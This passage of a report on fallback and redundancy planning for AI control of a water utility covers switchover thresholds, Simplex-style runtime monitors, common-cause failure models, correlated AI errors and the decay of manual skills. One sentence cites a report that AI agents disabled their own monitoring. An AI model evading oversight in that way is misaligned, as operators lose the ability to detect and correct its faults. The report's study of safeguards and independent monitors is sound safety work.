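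Simple models disagree with the AI most often in unusual conditions, such as a storm, when a good AI is also most valuable. Staff should respond to a disagreement by checking an independent measurement, because the disagreement doesn't by itself show which of the two is wrong.

### False alarms against missed faults

With any threshold for disagreement between the two chlorine sensors, the company will get some false alarms and miss some faults. Suppose the random difference between two healthy sensors' readings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 milligrams per litre, and the sensors report 288 times a day. The table shows what happens when one of them develops an error of 0.15 milligrams per litre.

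| Alarm when the sensors differ by more than | False alarms | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, on one reading | 13 a day | 84% on each reading |
| 0.15, on one reading | About 5 a week | 50% on each reading |
| 0.20, on one reading | 1 in 8 weeks | 16% on each reading |
| 0.10, on three readings in a row | 1 in 5 weeks | 60% within three readings |

Waiting for three readings removes nearly all the false alarms that the most sensitive setting produces and still catches most of the faults, but it leaves ten fewer minutes before harm occurs. The figures make this method look slightly better than it is, because they assume that each reading is independent of the one before, while real sensors tend to stay wrong in the same direction for a while.

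The error of 0.6 in the example would trigger any of these alarms, so the company can use two thresholds. A difference of 0.10 on three readings alerts the staff, and a larger difference that could endanger customers automatically triggers the switch to simpler control. Industrial safety systems commonly work this way. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows an alarm level at which staff act and, beyond it, a trip level at which equipment shuts down automatically.

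A missed fault is usually worse than a false alarm, but frequent false alarms can cause missed faults because people turn the alarms off. Before the failure at Herricks, one of the two dosing pumps had been working erratically. To avoid alarms, staff had blocked the automatic shutdown that applied when that pump was in use, so the works kept running after the chlorine stopped. At Glassford, the employee who first visited the site asked the control centre to suppress further alarms because he thought the instrument was merely awaiting repair.

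### Transfer without a jump

Suppose the AI is running a pumping station at 200 cubic metres an hour when it crashes, and the fixed schedule calls for 500. Starting the extra pumps all at once sends a pressure wave down the main that can burst an old pipe. The controller should begin at 200 and add 50 every five minutes, reaching 500 after half an hour. The company has to include that half hour in its time condition.

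The backup controller can also cause a jump if it keeps a running total of past errors. Many controllers do this so that they push harder the longer an error lasts. If such a controller has sat idle behind the AI for months, the total may be meaningless, and the controller may open every valve fully when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller continuously copy the equipment's actual setting, so that it starts from that setting.

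But copying the AI's last setting is a mistake when that setting is wrong. A smooth transfer from a chlorine dose of 0.9 would keep the dose too low for longer. The water company therefore needs a backup that starts from the last value and moves gradually after a crash, but goes straight to a known fixed value after a wrong output. For chlorine, that value should err on the high side. US rules let companies exceed the normal maximum for as long as public health requires it, according to J. J. Keller's *General requirements*.

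An abrupt stop may also leave equipment in an unusual position, so a switchover that works after an orderly shutdown may fail after a crash. At an Iowa water utility in April 2026, a coding error kept a blending valve from resetting unless one treatment unit had completed a full normal shutdown. This upset the chlorine levels, though the state found no risk to public health, Western Iowa Today reported.

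### Holding the last setting

When a controller stops receiving instructions, the easiest fallback to program is to keep the last one. This is safe if the process changes slowly, the setting was right, and somebody will notice before it goes out of date, as with the reservoir that could spare six hours. A train that holds its last speed may be in danger within seconds, but stopping it is usually safe. Keeping a patient's ventilator at its last setting is much safer than stopping it.

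The chlorine concentration depends on which setting the controller holds. Suppose the dose is 1.5 milligrams per litre. If the controller holds the pump's speed and the water flow halves at night, the concentration doubles to 3. If it holds the ratio of chlorine to water, the pump slows with the flow and the concentration stays at 1.5.

A dosing pump that keeps running after the water stops flowing can quickly do harm. In 2019, a reservoir downstream of a dosing station in Queensland stopped taking water, but the station kept dosing chlorine into the main for six more minutes. The concentration stayed above 5 milligrams per litre for 15 minutes, until the analysers disabled the dosing unit, according to *2019/20: Woodhill Reservoir – Chlorine*.

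Even a held ratio goes out of date, because chlorine works more slowly in cold water. According to the eCFR tables, at a concentration of 0.8 milligrams per litre and a pH of 7.5, chlorine alone needs 83 minutes to inactivate 99.9% of the parasite *Giardia* at 20 °C, but 219 minutes at 5 °C. The water company's filters remove some of the parasites, but a fallback dose chosen in August could still be too weak in January. The company should set a fallback dose for each season, and the controller should hold the AI's last dose only for a short, fixed time before switching to the seasonal one.

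### When the safe state is a stop

If staff cannot trust any dose, they can stop sending out water. According to eCFR, US law requires a company that uses surface water without filtering it to have either redundant dosing equipment or an automatic shut-off that acts when chlorine falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. But the company must have the redundant equipment if the state decides that a shut-off would create an unreasonable health risk or interfere with firefighting.

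The fictional company's trigger for stopping its treatment works should take account of how much water is in the reservoirs. At 40% full, they hold 9.6 hours of average demand, so the works can stop for three hours while staff empty the contact tank, and no customer will notice. If the reservoirs were nearly empty, the same stop would cut off hospitals and fire hydrants.

Shutting a plant down can also cause problems even when the shutdown succeeds. In April 2023 a high-chlorine alarm shut down a small Scottish water treatment works. The employee who responded restarted it and found chlorine beyond the range of the monitors, and the team isolated the storage tank and sent for tankers. Eighteen customers made contact, mostly about low pressure or having no water, according to DWQR's *Tomich WTW Disinfection Issue*. Scottish Water first blamed a faulty pump. After the same thing happened four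 weeks later, it found that the shutdown had contributed to the hazard, because a badly seated valve let chlorine siphon into the pipe while the works was offline.

An automatic shutdown may also fail. DWQR found that an ineffective shutdown at Loch Calder in January 2024 let water continue to flow for about 20 minutes, affecting roughly 420 cubic metres. All these incidents involved conventional automation, but an AI would depend on the same pumps, valves and shutdowns.

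### The Simplex architecture

The methods so far respond after an AI has already done something wrong. In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a stricter approach called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the system can reach a state from which the simple controller could not recover it.

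Sha later explained the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, using a program that sorts a list. A fast, complex sorting program may contain errors, but a short check can show whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow, proven program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct list, usually at the speed of the fast program.

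Physical control is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command is the best one or even a correct one. Sha's monitor instead rejects any command that could take the system outside the region of recovery. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is new and complex. Its secondary software uses control laws that had been in service on the older 747 for more than 25 years. The aircraft should fly under the complex software only in conditions that the simple software could also handle.

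The water company can work out the range of levels from which the backup can recover at one of its reservoirs. In the worst case, customers draw 700 cubic metres an hour for six hours. The backup is a fixed rule that runs the pumps at 600 an hour, but it may take two hours to start because a technician has to drive to the station. The reservoir loses 1,400 cubic metres during those two hours and another 400 over the next four. The backup can therefore recover only if the reservoir holds at least 1,800 cubic metres above its permitted minimum when the switch happens. If the monitor checks once an hour, the reservoir could lose another 700 before the next check, so the monitor has to take control from the AI at 2,500 cubic metres above the minimum.

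In the example from the first section, the reservoir held 3,000 cubic metres above its minimum, so the AI would have only 500 to work with. If the backup could start at once, the threshold would drop to 1,300. A slow or weak backup therefore costs money every day, even if the company never needs it, because the AI has to keep more water in reserve.

Sha also set three conditions for the simple part: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it, it must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design allows for. The backup's actual independence is a matter for the redundancy plan.

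### Runtime assurance and machine learning

Engineers have since applied Simplex to aircraft and spacecraft under the name runtime assurance (*GURU*, 2026). It is now also used with machine-learning controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment cannot cover every situation a learned controller will encounter, so some protection has to act while the system runs.

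Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on real hardware. A neural network balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm, with a simple conventional controller as a backup. The researchers calculated an index of instability from the angles and speeds. According to their model, the simple controller could always recover the pendulum if the index was below 1. A monitor checked the index every two milliseconds and also checked that the network was still producing new commands.

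In the illustrated test, a hard push made the network drive the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied it, and returned control to the network only when the index fell to 0.1. The wide gap between the two thresholds, 0.1 and 1, keeps the system from switching back and forth between controllers. The water company needs a similar gap between its thresholds for leaving and resuming AI control.

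A pendulum has only four quantities to track, whereas a water network has hundreds. The researchers note that some methods of calculating the recoverable region do not scale to complex systems. In their second experiment, with a wheeled robot in a corridor, they used simple limits, such as on distance from obstacles. The water company would probably have to set similarly simple limits for each reservoir.

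*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports the test closest to infrastructure, in which an AI was trained to control a small simulated power grid. Before each action, a fixed program simulated the effect and substituted a conservative action if the original would overload a line. Across 30 runs of up to 200 steps each, the AI kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps without this check and 188 with it. After forced line failures, the AI without the check lasted fewer than 50 steps on average, while a two-level version with the check kept the grid running to the end.

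Random actions with the same kind of check lasted only 102 steps, fewer than the AI managed without a check. The check could reject individual bad actions but could not make up for a bad controller. The results are encouraging but probably too favourable, since a simulator can predict a simulated grid better than a real one.

*Towards Safe World Models* adds that runtime assurance cannot protect against a hazard nobody can observe. The method suits pumping well because reservoir levels are easy to measure. It suits disinfection less well because no sensor counts live microbes from minute to minute, so the water company has to rely on chlorine readings instead.

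### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA and its partners ask for most of these elements, in general terms, in their guidance on AI in operational technology. They recommend setting thresholds for returning to systems without AI, for example when the AI's output falls below performance or safety requirements. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should also update their existing safety and incident plans with procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI, since each AI system introduces new ways to fail.

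The agencies tell companies to list the components that rely on the AI as well as the AI itself, because bypassing the AI can cut off data that another program needs. They also advise companies to make sure vendor contracts let them decide when to disable AI features, and to know how often to expect false alarms compared with real faults. The agencies say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

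The guidance is voluntary. It recommends regular reviews and audits but sets no threshold values, no maximum switchover time and no schedule for testing a switchover, so a company could meet every written recommendation without ever having switched off its AI.

### Who may order the switch

The water company might turn the guidance into a table like this one, which staff can read at three in the morning.

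| What happens | Who or what switches | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The independent sensor shows chlorine below 0.3 on three readings | The control system, automatically | The fixed dose for the season |
| The AI's heartbeat is missing for 15 minutes | The control system, automatically | The last pumping targets for an hour, then a fixed schedule |
| A reservoir reaches its recovery threshold | The control system, automatically | The fixed rule for that reservoir |
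| The AI's dose and the simple model disagree for 30 minutes | The shift supervisor | The fixed dose for the season |
| Staff suspect that attackers have reached the AI | The shift supervisor | Fixed settings, with the AI's connection cut |
| The demand forecast is wrong by more than 10% on two days in a week | The planning engineer, by the next working day | Last week's figures for the same weekday |

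When a fault leaves little time to respond, the switch to simpler control needs to be automatic, because people who have been watching an AI can be slow to take over. For other faults, the supervisor on duty should be able to order the switch without calling a manager or the vendor. For example, Gamble and Gao wrote that Google's staff could leave the cooling AI's control at any time, and that the system would then transfer smoothly to the rules already in use on site.

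The costs justify a low threshold for switching. If a needless switch costs $2,000 in electricity and staff time, and letting poorly disinfected water reach customers costs $500,000, switching is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 0.4%. For the detector in the first section, one alarm in eleven was real, a chance of about 9%. The supervisor should therefore switch at every alarm, and managers should not treat the ten needless switches as mistakes.

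Switching back to the AI should require more authority than switching away from it, and disabling the fallback should require the most. At Herricks, staff had talked to a team leader and the control centre about blocking the shutdown, but had not followed the formal procedure for taking critical equipment out of service. Following it might have made the continuing risk more visible. At Glassford, the control centre did not know that the chlorine dose depended on the sensor whose signal had failed. Screens should always show what is controlling each process and who has disabled which protection.

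The switch and the alarms must not run through the AI or the computer that hosts it. Otherwise, a crash can disable them just when staff need them, and attackers who control the AI can block them. Nesti and colleagues put the monitor and the simple controller in a separate, isolated part of the computer, and the neural network driving the pendulum had no direct access to the motor. A newer reason for this separation is that AI agents have weakened the monitoring of their own work in recorded cases, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

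At the water company, each local controller accepts targets from the AI only while it receives a permission signal from the control room. If the supervisor uses the switch or a cable breaks, the signal stops and the controller returns to its fixed rules. The independent chlorine sensor is wired to its own alarm in the control room. An attacker who faked a low reading could force the company off its AI, but customers would still receive safe water, with a little more chlorine.

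## The redundancy plan: what takes over, and whether it fails with the AI

Once the fallback mechanism has removed the AI from control, something else has to set the pumping targets and chlorine doses. The water company could use conventional automation, a second AI model, crews at the sites or another control centre. It needs to know how quickly each can take over and how much water each can deliver. It also needs to know whether the event that disabled the AI would disable the replacement too, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

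### Four possible replacements

The guidance from CISA and its partners gives no speeds, capacities or costs for the systems that might replace an AI, so the figures in this table are assumptions for the example.

| Replacement | Time to take over | Water it can deliver | Yearly upkeep | What it shares with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional automation | 2 to 30 minutes | Normal demand, with a higher electricity bill | $40,000, mostly an engineer's time | Sensors, pumps, power and usually SCADA |
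| A second AI, already running alongside | A few minutes | Normal demand at nearly the usual cost | $200,000 for the licence and checks | Sensors, past data and SCADA, perhaps also the cloud and network |
| Local manual control | 1 to 3 hours, mostly driving | 65,000 cubic metres a day if crews run some of the stations, much less if they run all 120 | $150,000 for training and extra shifts | Pumps, valves and power |
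| Another control centre | 30 to 60 minutes | Whatever its own software allows | $500,000 for the building and equipment | Often the same AI, SCADA software and telephone network |

A second control centre is the most expensive option and may not help at all if the AI is lost. It protects the company from a fire or flood in the main control room, but if both rooms get their schedules from the same cloud service, losing that service leaves both without a schedule.

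A second AI can take over in minutes only if it is already receiving live data and producing schedules that nobody uses. If the vendor has to install and train it after the first one fails, the water company will wait weeks. Crews at the sites rely least on the systems the AI needs, because they can read a gauge and turn a valve without any network, but they are slow. The company would therefore probably start with conventional automation and send crews only to the stations where the automation doesn't work.

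### The beta-factor model

Suppose the AI and its backup each fail 5% of the times the company needs them to work. If the failures are independent, both fail 5% of 5% of those times, which is 0.25%, or one in 400.

The beta-factor model, a standard tool in industrial safety, drops the assumption of independence. It divides each system's failures into a fraction β that strikes both systems at once and a remainder that strikes each one separately. If each system fails with probability p, then

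probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If the systems share a tenth of their failures, β is 0.1. Shared causes then make both systems fail on 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, of demands. Independent failures coincide on 4.5% × 4.5%, or about 0.2%. In total, both systems fail on about 0.7% of demands, nearly three times the first estimate, and shared causes account for more than two thirds of those failures.

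| Share of failures in common (β) | Both fail, if each fails on 5% of demands | Both fail, if each fails on 1% of demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 0.50% |

With a β of 0.1, making each system five times as reliable cuts joint failures by a factor of 6.5, compared with 25 if the systems were independent. Adding a third system of the same kind helps even less. If the shared causes disable all three, they still fail together on 0.51% of demands. Halving the shared causes between the original two would reduce joint failures slightly further, to 0.48%, and would probably cost less.

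The model is crude because it assumes that both systems fail equally often and that a shared cause always disables both. For a backup as different from the AI as a fixed rule, β can only be a rough judgement. But a rough β is still better than none, because leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

### Programs that failed together

Two copies of a program contain the same errors. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each result. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

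*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence system, which had to decide whether radar echoes came from a threat. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

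Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post. Some programs failed together because the students who wrote them had made the same mistake, overlooking one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

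Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They argued that a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. The UCLA study had not reported a test for such shared failures. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A team led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, had examined 20 other programs and had also rejected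 the assumption that programs fail independently. The team's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that experience with hardware can mislead because physical parts can wear out independently, but nobody can assume that design faults are independent.

The reply is convincing about independence, though all of these university experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson found that a single program failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs and a group of three voting together on 0.004%, and they did not conclude that redundancy was useless.

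In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding tools, using 23 models in total, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-input run, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs, across all three languages, made the same mistake of calculating the circle passing through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

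Voting in threes still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. However, one bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Correlated errors among AI models

A backup AI would make its own decisions, so the company also needs to know whether different models make the same mistakes. The best evidence concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different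 companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Large groups of models therefore contain less independent judgement than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the number of independent votes in a group of k models as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined, the total could not exceed 2.6. The group scored 72.0% on one test and its best member 71.8%. On two other tests the best member clearly beat the group. A vote of 15 models on Colombian law also did worse than the best one, with 84.3% against 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The right answer was nearly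 always available, but voting could not find it.

Checking only how often pairs of models fail together can make a group look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on difficult mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. That figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

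Choosing a different family of models seems to help, but less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one method of reading the models' internal states, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two systems that each fail on 5% of demands had those correlations, both would fail on about 2.0% and 1.5% of demands, instead of the 0.25% expected under independence. In the study, mixing families made little consistent difference to how often both models accepted a false claim: the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Each model's accuracy mattered more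 than its family.

Shared errors also become more common in difficult cases, which is when the company would most need a second opinion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs written by 12 models. The programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, than on ordinary ones. Letting five programs vote achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% if one model had written all five.

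These studies used exam questions, factual claims and short programs. The water company's AI forecasts demand and schedules pumps, so its errors may be more or less correlated with a rival model's than the studies found. The company can measure this by running both models on its own past data. Three years contain 26,280 hours. If each model's forecast is badly wrong in 1,314 of them, or 5%, and the errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 66 hours. If the company finds 400 such hours, or 1.5%, that is about six times as many as independent errors would produce. It should also count separate storms and heatwaves, because 400 bad hours may come from only ten events.

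### A second AI from another vendor

Buying from two vendors does not guarantee two different models, because both vendors may license the same one. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Vendors may also use the same software library. If both vendors train their models on the water company's records, and those records include no severe drought, neither model will have learned how customers behave in one.

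Many of the other things two AI systems share have nothing to do with AI. The water company could list the last 20 times it lost the use of its AI and check whether each cause would also have disabled or misled a second vendor's model.

| Cause | Losses | Also affects a second AI in the same cloud | Also affects a second AI on site with its own sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the first vendor's software | 8 | 0 | 0 |
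| Broken telephone line to the cloud | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Outage at the cloud provider | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong sensor readings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Weather or demand unlike anything in the company's records | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 2 |

If the second AI runs in the same cloud, it shares 12 of the 20 losses, so β is 0.6. If each AI fails on 5% of demands, both fail on 3.0%. The company has paid for a complete second system but avoided only two failures in five. Moving the second AI on site and giving it separate sensors reduces β to 0.1 and joint failures to 0.7%. In this example, those two changes reduce joint failures more than the choice of vendor does.

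The list has to include physical equipment as well as software. Two programs on separate virtual machines may be running on one physical computer, and ASD's ACSC (2026), the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, names such shared machines among the dependencies to remove before isolation. Two telephone companies may also rent space in the same cable. An order to stop using AI, or an attack on a library that both vendors use, could remove both systems on the same day even if the past record shows no such event.

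### How conventional automation decays

Fixed rules need no training data or cloud, so they avoid most of these shared causes. But nobody depends on them while the AI is running the system, so they can stop being a usable backup without anyone noticing.

The backups' settings go out of date first. Suppose engineers wrote a schedule in 2023 that pumps 1,000 cubic metres a day into a reservoir, which matched demand. Since then, an estate with 2,000 residents has opened nearby and uses another 300 cubic metres a day. The AI learned the new demand from the data, but the fixed schedule did not change. If the reservoir holds 1,200 cubic metres above its minimum, the old schedule will seem to work for three days, and the reservoir will reach its minimum after four.

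The software may also disappear. An accountant who finds a $15,000 licence for a scheduling program that nobody has opened in two years has a good reason to cancel it. Similarly, a new pumping station connected only to the AI has no fixed rule to return to, and an old rule that can only turn pumps on or off may not work with new variable-speed pumps.

The most serious form of decay affects the plant itself. Suppose the company has the capacity to treat and pump 90,000 cubic metres of water a day. The AI can deliver 88,000 of that, but fixed rules can deliver only 82,000 because they leave some pumps idle while others are at their limit. Either was enough when demand was 75,000. If demand grows to 88,000, the AI lets the company postpone building a new treatment works, which looks like an excellent return on the software. But without the AI, the company would be 6,000 cubic metres a day short.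 Its usual 30,000 in storage would cover the gap for five days, and then it would have to ration water.

The service came to depend on the AI without anyone deciding that it should, because each year's growth was small and the AI handled it. Updating the demand figures in the old schedule would not close the gap, because its rules leave pumps idle. The company would need better rules or more equipment.

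The company can slow this decay by treating the fixed rules as part of the working system. It can require that every new station's controller be able to run without the AI before the station opens, and that one named engineer approve cancelling any licence the backup depends on. Every month, a computer can also apply the fixed schedule to the previous month's actual demand and calculate how low each reservoir would have fallen. This takes an hour or two and would have revealed both the new estate and the shrinking margin. It would not reveal a seized valve, so the company also needs to test real equipment.

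### Functions that people cannot take over

When a function is too fast for people or involves too many simultaneous decisions, fixed rules can sometimes replace the AI. Protective relays have long used them to disconnect faulty power lines in a fraction of a second, and 120 local controllers can each keep a reservoir full without data from the others. The difficult cases are functions that fixed rules can't handle well either, such as running the whole water network at 98% of its capacity or balancing a grid that depends on thousands of small batteries.

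One option is to kea non-AI path for every essential function. CISA and its partners lean this way, since they want a non-AI failsafe for any process that uses AI. A fixed rule is simple enough to verify, and it survives events that would disable every AI at once, including an order to switch them off. It only has to deliver the minimum service level, so it can be much less efficient than the AI. Critics can object that some functions have no such rule, and that a neglected rule is worse than none because managers will rely on it. The 82,000 cubic metres in the example illustrate both problems. These objections are a reason to measure what the non-AI path can deliver. They justify giving it up only where it delivers less than the minimum and nobody can afford to improve it.

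Companies could instead invest in several independent AI systems. This would preserve the plant's full capacity, and a second AI that produces schedules every day is less likely to decay than rules that nobody runs. Redundancy can also help without full independence, as it did for the groups of three in the 1986 and 2026 experiments. But the programs in those experiments had one right answer to vote on. Two pumping schedules can both be good and still be incompatible, and their average may be worse than either. Knight and Leveson noted in 1990 that designers who want programs to vote usually have to prescribe how the programs work, which makes them more alike. According to the studies of language models, the systems are also most likely to fail together in unusual conditions.

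A second AI may be more useful as a check than as a replacement. Knight and Leveson described two systems of the 1980s that compared a pair of programs for this purpose. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount for too long, and the crew could land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. A second AI with the same 5% error rate would expose about 70% of the first one's errors by disagreeing, if their errors had the correlation of 0.26 measured between model families. But the company would still need something simpler to take over after a disagreement.

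The strictest response is to forbid such dependence. It is cheapest to prevent early, before a company has postponed its new treatment works and reassigned the engineers who understood the old rules. CISA and its partners go part of the way, advising companies to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. A ban could go further and require that AI never run a plant beyond the point where simpler control could still deliver the minimum service. Customers would then pay for pumps and power lines that better software could have made unnecessary. A ban would also be hard to enforce when dependence grows by 1% a year, and it would not help a company that already depends on its AI.

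The evidence favours a non-AI backup wherever losing the function could injure people within hours, because no study so far has found AI systems independent enough of one another to do without one. This is easy for chlorine, since a fixed dose costs little. For pumping, fixed rules deliver 82,000 cubic metres a day, and contracts with industrial customers can save another 6,000, so the water company may rely on its AI only up to a demand of 88,000. To meet higher demand, it has to improve the rules or build the treatment works. It might still buy a second AI, mainly in case the first vendor goes bankrupt, since pumping by fixed rules for a year would cost far more in electricity than doing so for a weekend.

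## Whether staff can still run the system by hand

Manual control at the sites is the backup that shares least with the AI, but it works only if the company has enough staff who remember how to do the work.

### How many people it takes

If the water company loses only its AI, it needs few extra people, because conventional automation runs the pumps. But every shift still needs someone who can set a chlorine dose. Covering every shift takes five such employees, because a week has 168 hours, each employee works 40, and about 15% of staff are away at any time on leave, sick or in training. With only three, some shifts will have nobody who can set a dose.

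Running the system by hand takes much more work if the control room also loses contact with the stations and the local controllers can't be left to run unattended. Suppose each of the 120 sites then needs a visit every four hours, and each visit takes half an hour including travel. Each round takes 60 hours of work, so 15 people have to be in the field at all times.

| Staff needed for all 120 sites | People |
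|---|---|
| In the field at any moment | 15 |
| With an hour of each eight-hour shift for breaks and handover | 17 |
| To cover a whole week, at 40 hours each | 72 |
| With 15% of staff away | 85 |

Half an hour per visit is optimistic, because most of the power companies in the FERC study expected crews to have trouble getting through traffic. If each visit took 45 minutes, the company would need 127 people.

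Suppose the company employed 90 field technicians before it automated its stations and employs 40 now. The 90 were just enough to cover every site by hand. About 34 of the 40 are at work in a given week, and they would each have to work twelve hours a day with no day off to cover every site. At normal hours they can cover 56 sites. If a technician costs $80,000 a year, the cut saves $4 million a year, so the company is unlikely to rehire 50 technicians for an emergency that may never come. It has to reduce the number of visits instead.

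To meet the mitigation plan's 65,000 cubic metres a day, crews might have to run 50 stations by hand and leave the other 70 on their local controllers, with one visit a day. This takes 1,295 hours of field work a week, or about 44 paid hours for each of the 34 technicians. Urgent repairs could easily raise that to 51. The crews could keep this up for a few weeks, but three months, the Australian target for isolation, would be very hard without contractors or borrowed staff.

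The control room gets busier too. If crews visit all 120 sites every four hours and report each reading by telephone, a call comes in every two minutes. Somebody has to answer it, write down the level and decide whether to change anything.

These figures also assume that any technician can run any station by hand. If 16 of the 40 joined after the stations were automated and have never done so, each of them has to go out with an experienced colleague at first. The 40 then form only 24 crews, which can cover 34 sites instead of 56.

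### Why automation removes the practice people need

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem. Designers often regard people as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. Staff are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The automation also takes over the routine work on which staff would have practised.

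An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets it swinging back and forth. According to Bainbridge, someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become a beginner again. That person also finds it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Because people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than normal.

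Knowledge fades similarly, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by operating it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone doesn't replace practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The water company's 16 newer technicians belong to one of those later generations.

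Watching the automation does not preserve the skill either. Even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a log is a common remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the staff would switch the process to manual.

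Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their staff rarely have to intervene. Bainbridge based this on earlier studies and industrial experience, and did not measure how much skill people lose or how fast.

### Hand skills and thinking skills

Aviation has the best evidence, though it concerns ordinary automation rather than AI. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer turned off. When they flew the arrival this way, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes,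 which was not significantly worse than with the autopilot.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without any of the errors the researchers counted. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The researchers also disabled the warning system and made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. At the water company, the equivalent mistake would be to doubt a chlorine sensor but keep following it without checking the independent one.

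Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. That figure is rough because the study had only 16 volunteers, and mind-wandering may not have caused the errors. The pilots navigated poorly, but the study can't show how much skill they had lost because it had no comparison group that had kept navigating without automation and no results from before the pilots began to use it.

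In a 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

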